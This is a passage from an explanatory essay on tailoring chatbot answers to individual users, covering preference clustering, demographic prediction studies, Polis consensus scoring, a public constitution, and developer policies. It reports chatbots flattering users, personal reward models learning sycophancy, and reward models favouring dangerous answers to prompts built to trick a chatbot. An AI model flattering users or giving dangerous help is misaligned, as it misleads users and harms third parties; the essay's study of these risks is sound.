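For now, modelling clusters of similar people seems safer than modelling each person separately when each has made few choices. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) found the same with 30 users of simulated robots, because estimates for individuals were unreliable and pooling similar people made them steadier. Individual models should do better with more data per person, but they still need monitoring, because an individual-level method in the film study had competitive average accuracy but served some clusters much better than others.

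It is also hard to tell when tailoring has worked. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' ratings of tailored answers had a correlation of about 0.3 with people's ratings, and trained people agreed with one another only moderately. Larger reward models are not reliably better at judging tailored answers. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a reward model with 20 billion parameters did worse than one with 7 billion from the same family on all three kinds of question.

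### What a person's demographic group reveals

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) found that giving a model separate components for different demographic groups did not significantly improve its predictions of who would find a text toxic. Asking users their age, sex and country would be the quickest way to tailor answers, but this result suggests that such facts may help little. The fallacy in the title is to treat every member of a group like its average, as also happens when people are sorted into coarse clusters.

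*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans of how offensive, polite, intimate, safe or positive various texts were. Giving a model each rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, while giving it an identification number for each rater improved them far more. For raters who were not in its training data, the demographic facts were almost useless. The small improvement came mostly from raters with a combination of traits that no other rater shared, so the model had been using the traits to identify individual raters.

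Politics is an exception. Sorensen and colleagues found that party and ideology predicted political opinions well, and that clustering people by their ratings alone largely reproduced the divide between liberals and conservatives. The clusters based on toxicity ratings cut across every demographic group.

People within the same country also disagree a great deal. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected the choices of 1,500 people in many countries, often about controversial subjects, and linked every rating to a detailed profile of the rater. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Community Alignment, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among answers to everyday questions that reflected different values, such as religious comfort or secular advice for someone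 who had suffered a loss. In all five countries most people were near the middle, but many leaned clearly towards tradition or secular values, and many towards security or self-expression, so a chatbot built for the average Indian would suit many Indians badly.

The same paper found that 21 chatbots were far more alike than people are. Their answers in English were nearly all secular and favoured self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of people. This also spoils the data companies collect. If a chatbot writes four answers and none is traditional, a rater with traditional values can't show that they would prefer one. Telling a chatbot to write four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment. Narrow choices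 may therefore explain why Eldagla and colleagues found so little individual variation in PRISM, but not why they found so little in Community Alignment.

### Statements that every group accepts

A company can look for rules that every group accepts instead of serving each group separately. Polis, an open-source program that Taiwan's government used in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber, does this with votes. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The program draws a map that puts people who vote alike close together, and divides them into a few groups without needing data on their age or party.

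Polis then estimates what share of each group agrees with each statement and multiplies the shares, so that a large group cannot outvote a small one. Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. If 90 per cent of the large group and 40 per cent of the small one accept a statement, 80 per cent of all participants accept it, but its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement that 70 per cent of each group accepts has less support overall but scores higher, at 0.49.

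In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public control of technology, used Polis to write a constitution for a chatbot, which is a list of principles that the model uses to judge its own answers during training. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups, which agreed on most statements. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written, and it put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic reported that a model trained on the public constitution was about as capable as one trained on the company's version and showed less social bias.

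The public constitution left out statements on which the groups disagreed, including one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving them out is reasonable for a shared document, but it does not resolve the disagreement between the people who wrote those two statements.

People inside a group can lose out too. In the second Polis example, 30 per cent of each group rejects the winning statement, 300 people in all. They outnumber the smaller group, but Polis doesn't treat them as a separate group because they vote like the rest of their own group on other matters. If it had put them in a third group, the statement's score would have fallen almost to zero. A vote to disagree also counts the same whether a person finds a rule slightly annoying or unbearable, as in the college example.

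### The case against fitting each person

A reward model trained on one person's choices will learn that person's weaknesses along with their tastes. For example, many people choose answers that agree with them. When a company pools the choices of people with opposing politics, some of this bias cancels out, since an answer that flatters one side annoys the other, but a personal reward model lacks that protection. The trials of AI companions and flattering chatbots described earlier suggest that people may come to want more of something that does them no good.

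Tailoring could also isolate people. Dong and colleagues warn of filter bubbles and ideological polarisation. If two neighbours ask about a local election and get different facts, they will find it harder to debate it, let alone agree. This would be a milder form of the echo chambers that one of Yudkowsky's readers feared, and the neighbours might not notice it.

Using one model for everybody doesn't avoid these dangers. A chatbot with a single reward model can flatter a user whose opinions appear in the conversation, and 21 chatbots that lean the same way provide common ground only by leaving out many people's values. A chatbot can also tailor its explanations without changing the facts. It can explain a vaccine's risks briefly to one person, at length to another, and with a religious comparison to a third, while giving all of them the same figures.

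Another advantage of the method Sorensen and colleagues propose is that it describes a person's values in ordinary words, which the person could read and correct. Somebody who always picks flattering answers could write that they would rather be told when they are wrong, and the system would then follow what they want on reflection. Not everybody will do this, and some people will object to a company keeping such a description.

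A chatbot may also need less stored information than companies assume. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that a profile of the user became less useful as the conversation revealed what the user wanted. Profiles helped most when the right answer depended on the person and nothing they had said so far indicated it. In the college example, the chatbot could ask students whether they need help with money.

### What developers say they want

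Published policies combine common rules with room for individual differences. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its chatbot Claude says that Claude should, where feasible, act in ways that people with very different values could reasonably accept. Claude should help people on their own terms and be wary of making the world less diverse, though this doesn't mean pleasing everyone. On contested political questions, it should by default be even-handed and keep its opinions to itself, much as a mediator would. It should also avoid flattering people and encourage only the kinds of reliance they would endorse on reflection.

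Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for ChatGPT, the chatbot should likewise take an objective point of view by default and avoid flattery, and users can adjust its manner within limits. In August 2025 OpenAI compared the document with the views of about 1,000 people around the world and changed some passages. It acknowledged that no single way of behaving would suit everyone.

Neither document contains a formula for weighing one user's needs against another's. That may be wise, because simple formulas can go badly wrong, but the companies still train their models on people's choices, and the training has to combine those choices somehow. Even if a company's policy is to respect everyone's values, its reward model may rank the answer about grants incorrectly.

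### Answers are easier to fit than lives

Tailoring answers to each user is a much smaller task than giving each person a life that suits them. A chatbot can give one student the answer they want about grants and another the answer they want about essays, because neither answer takes anything away from the other student. If an answer doesn't suit a user, the chatbot can give a better one a few seconds later, and the user doesn't have to leave home to get it.

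Even so, some answers affect people other than the one who asks. Siththaranjan and colleagues examined a dataset in which some raters picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. A model trained only on the choices about helpfulness gave the dangerous answer the higher score 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained only on the choices about harm and 25 per cent for one trained on both. When they had a model estimate a range of scores for each answer and judged the answer by the low end of that range, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Tailoring answers to the user would not protect the people whom a dangerous answer might hurt, because they take no part in the conversation.

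Most of what people want from life involves other people far more than a chatbot's answer does. A chatbot that knew Stephen perfectly could write him an excellent letter to Helen in the tone he likes. A reward model trained on his choices would score that letter highly whether or not she wanted to hear from him.
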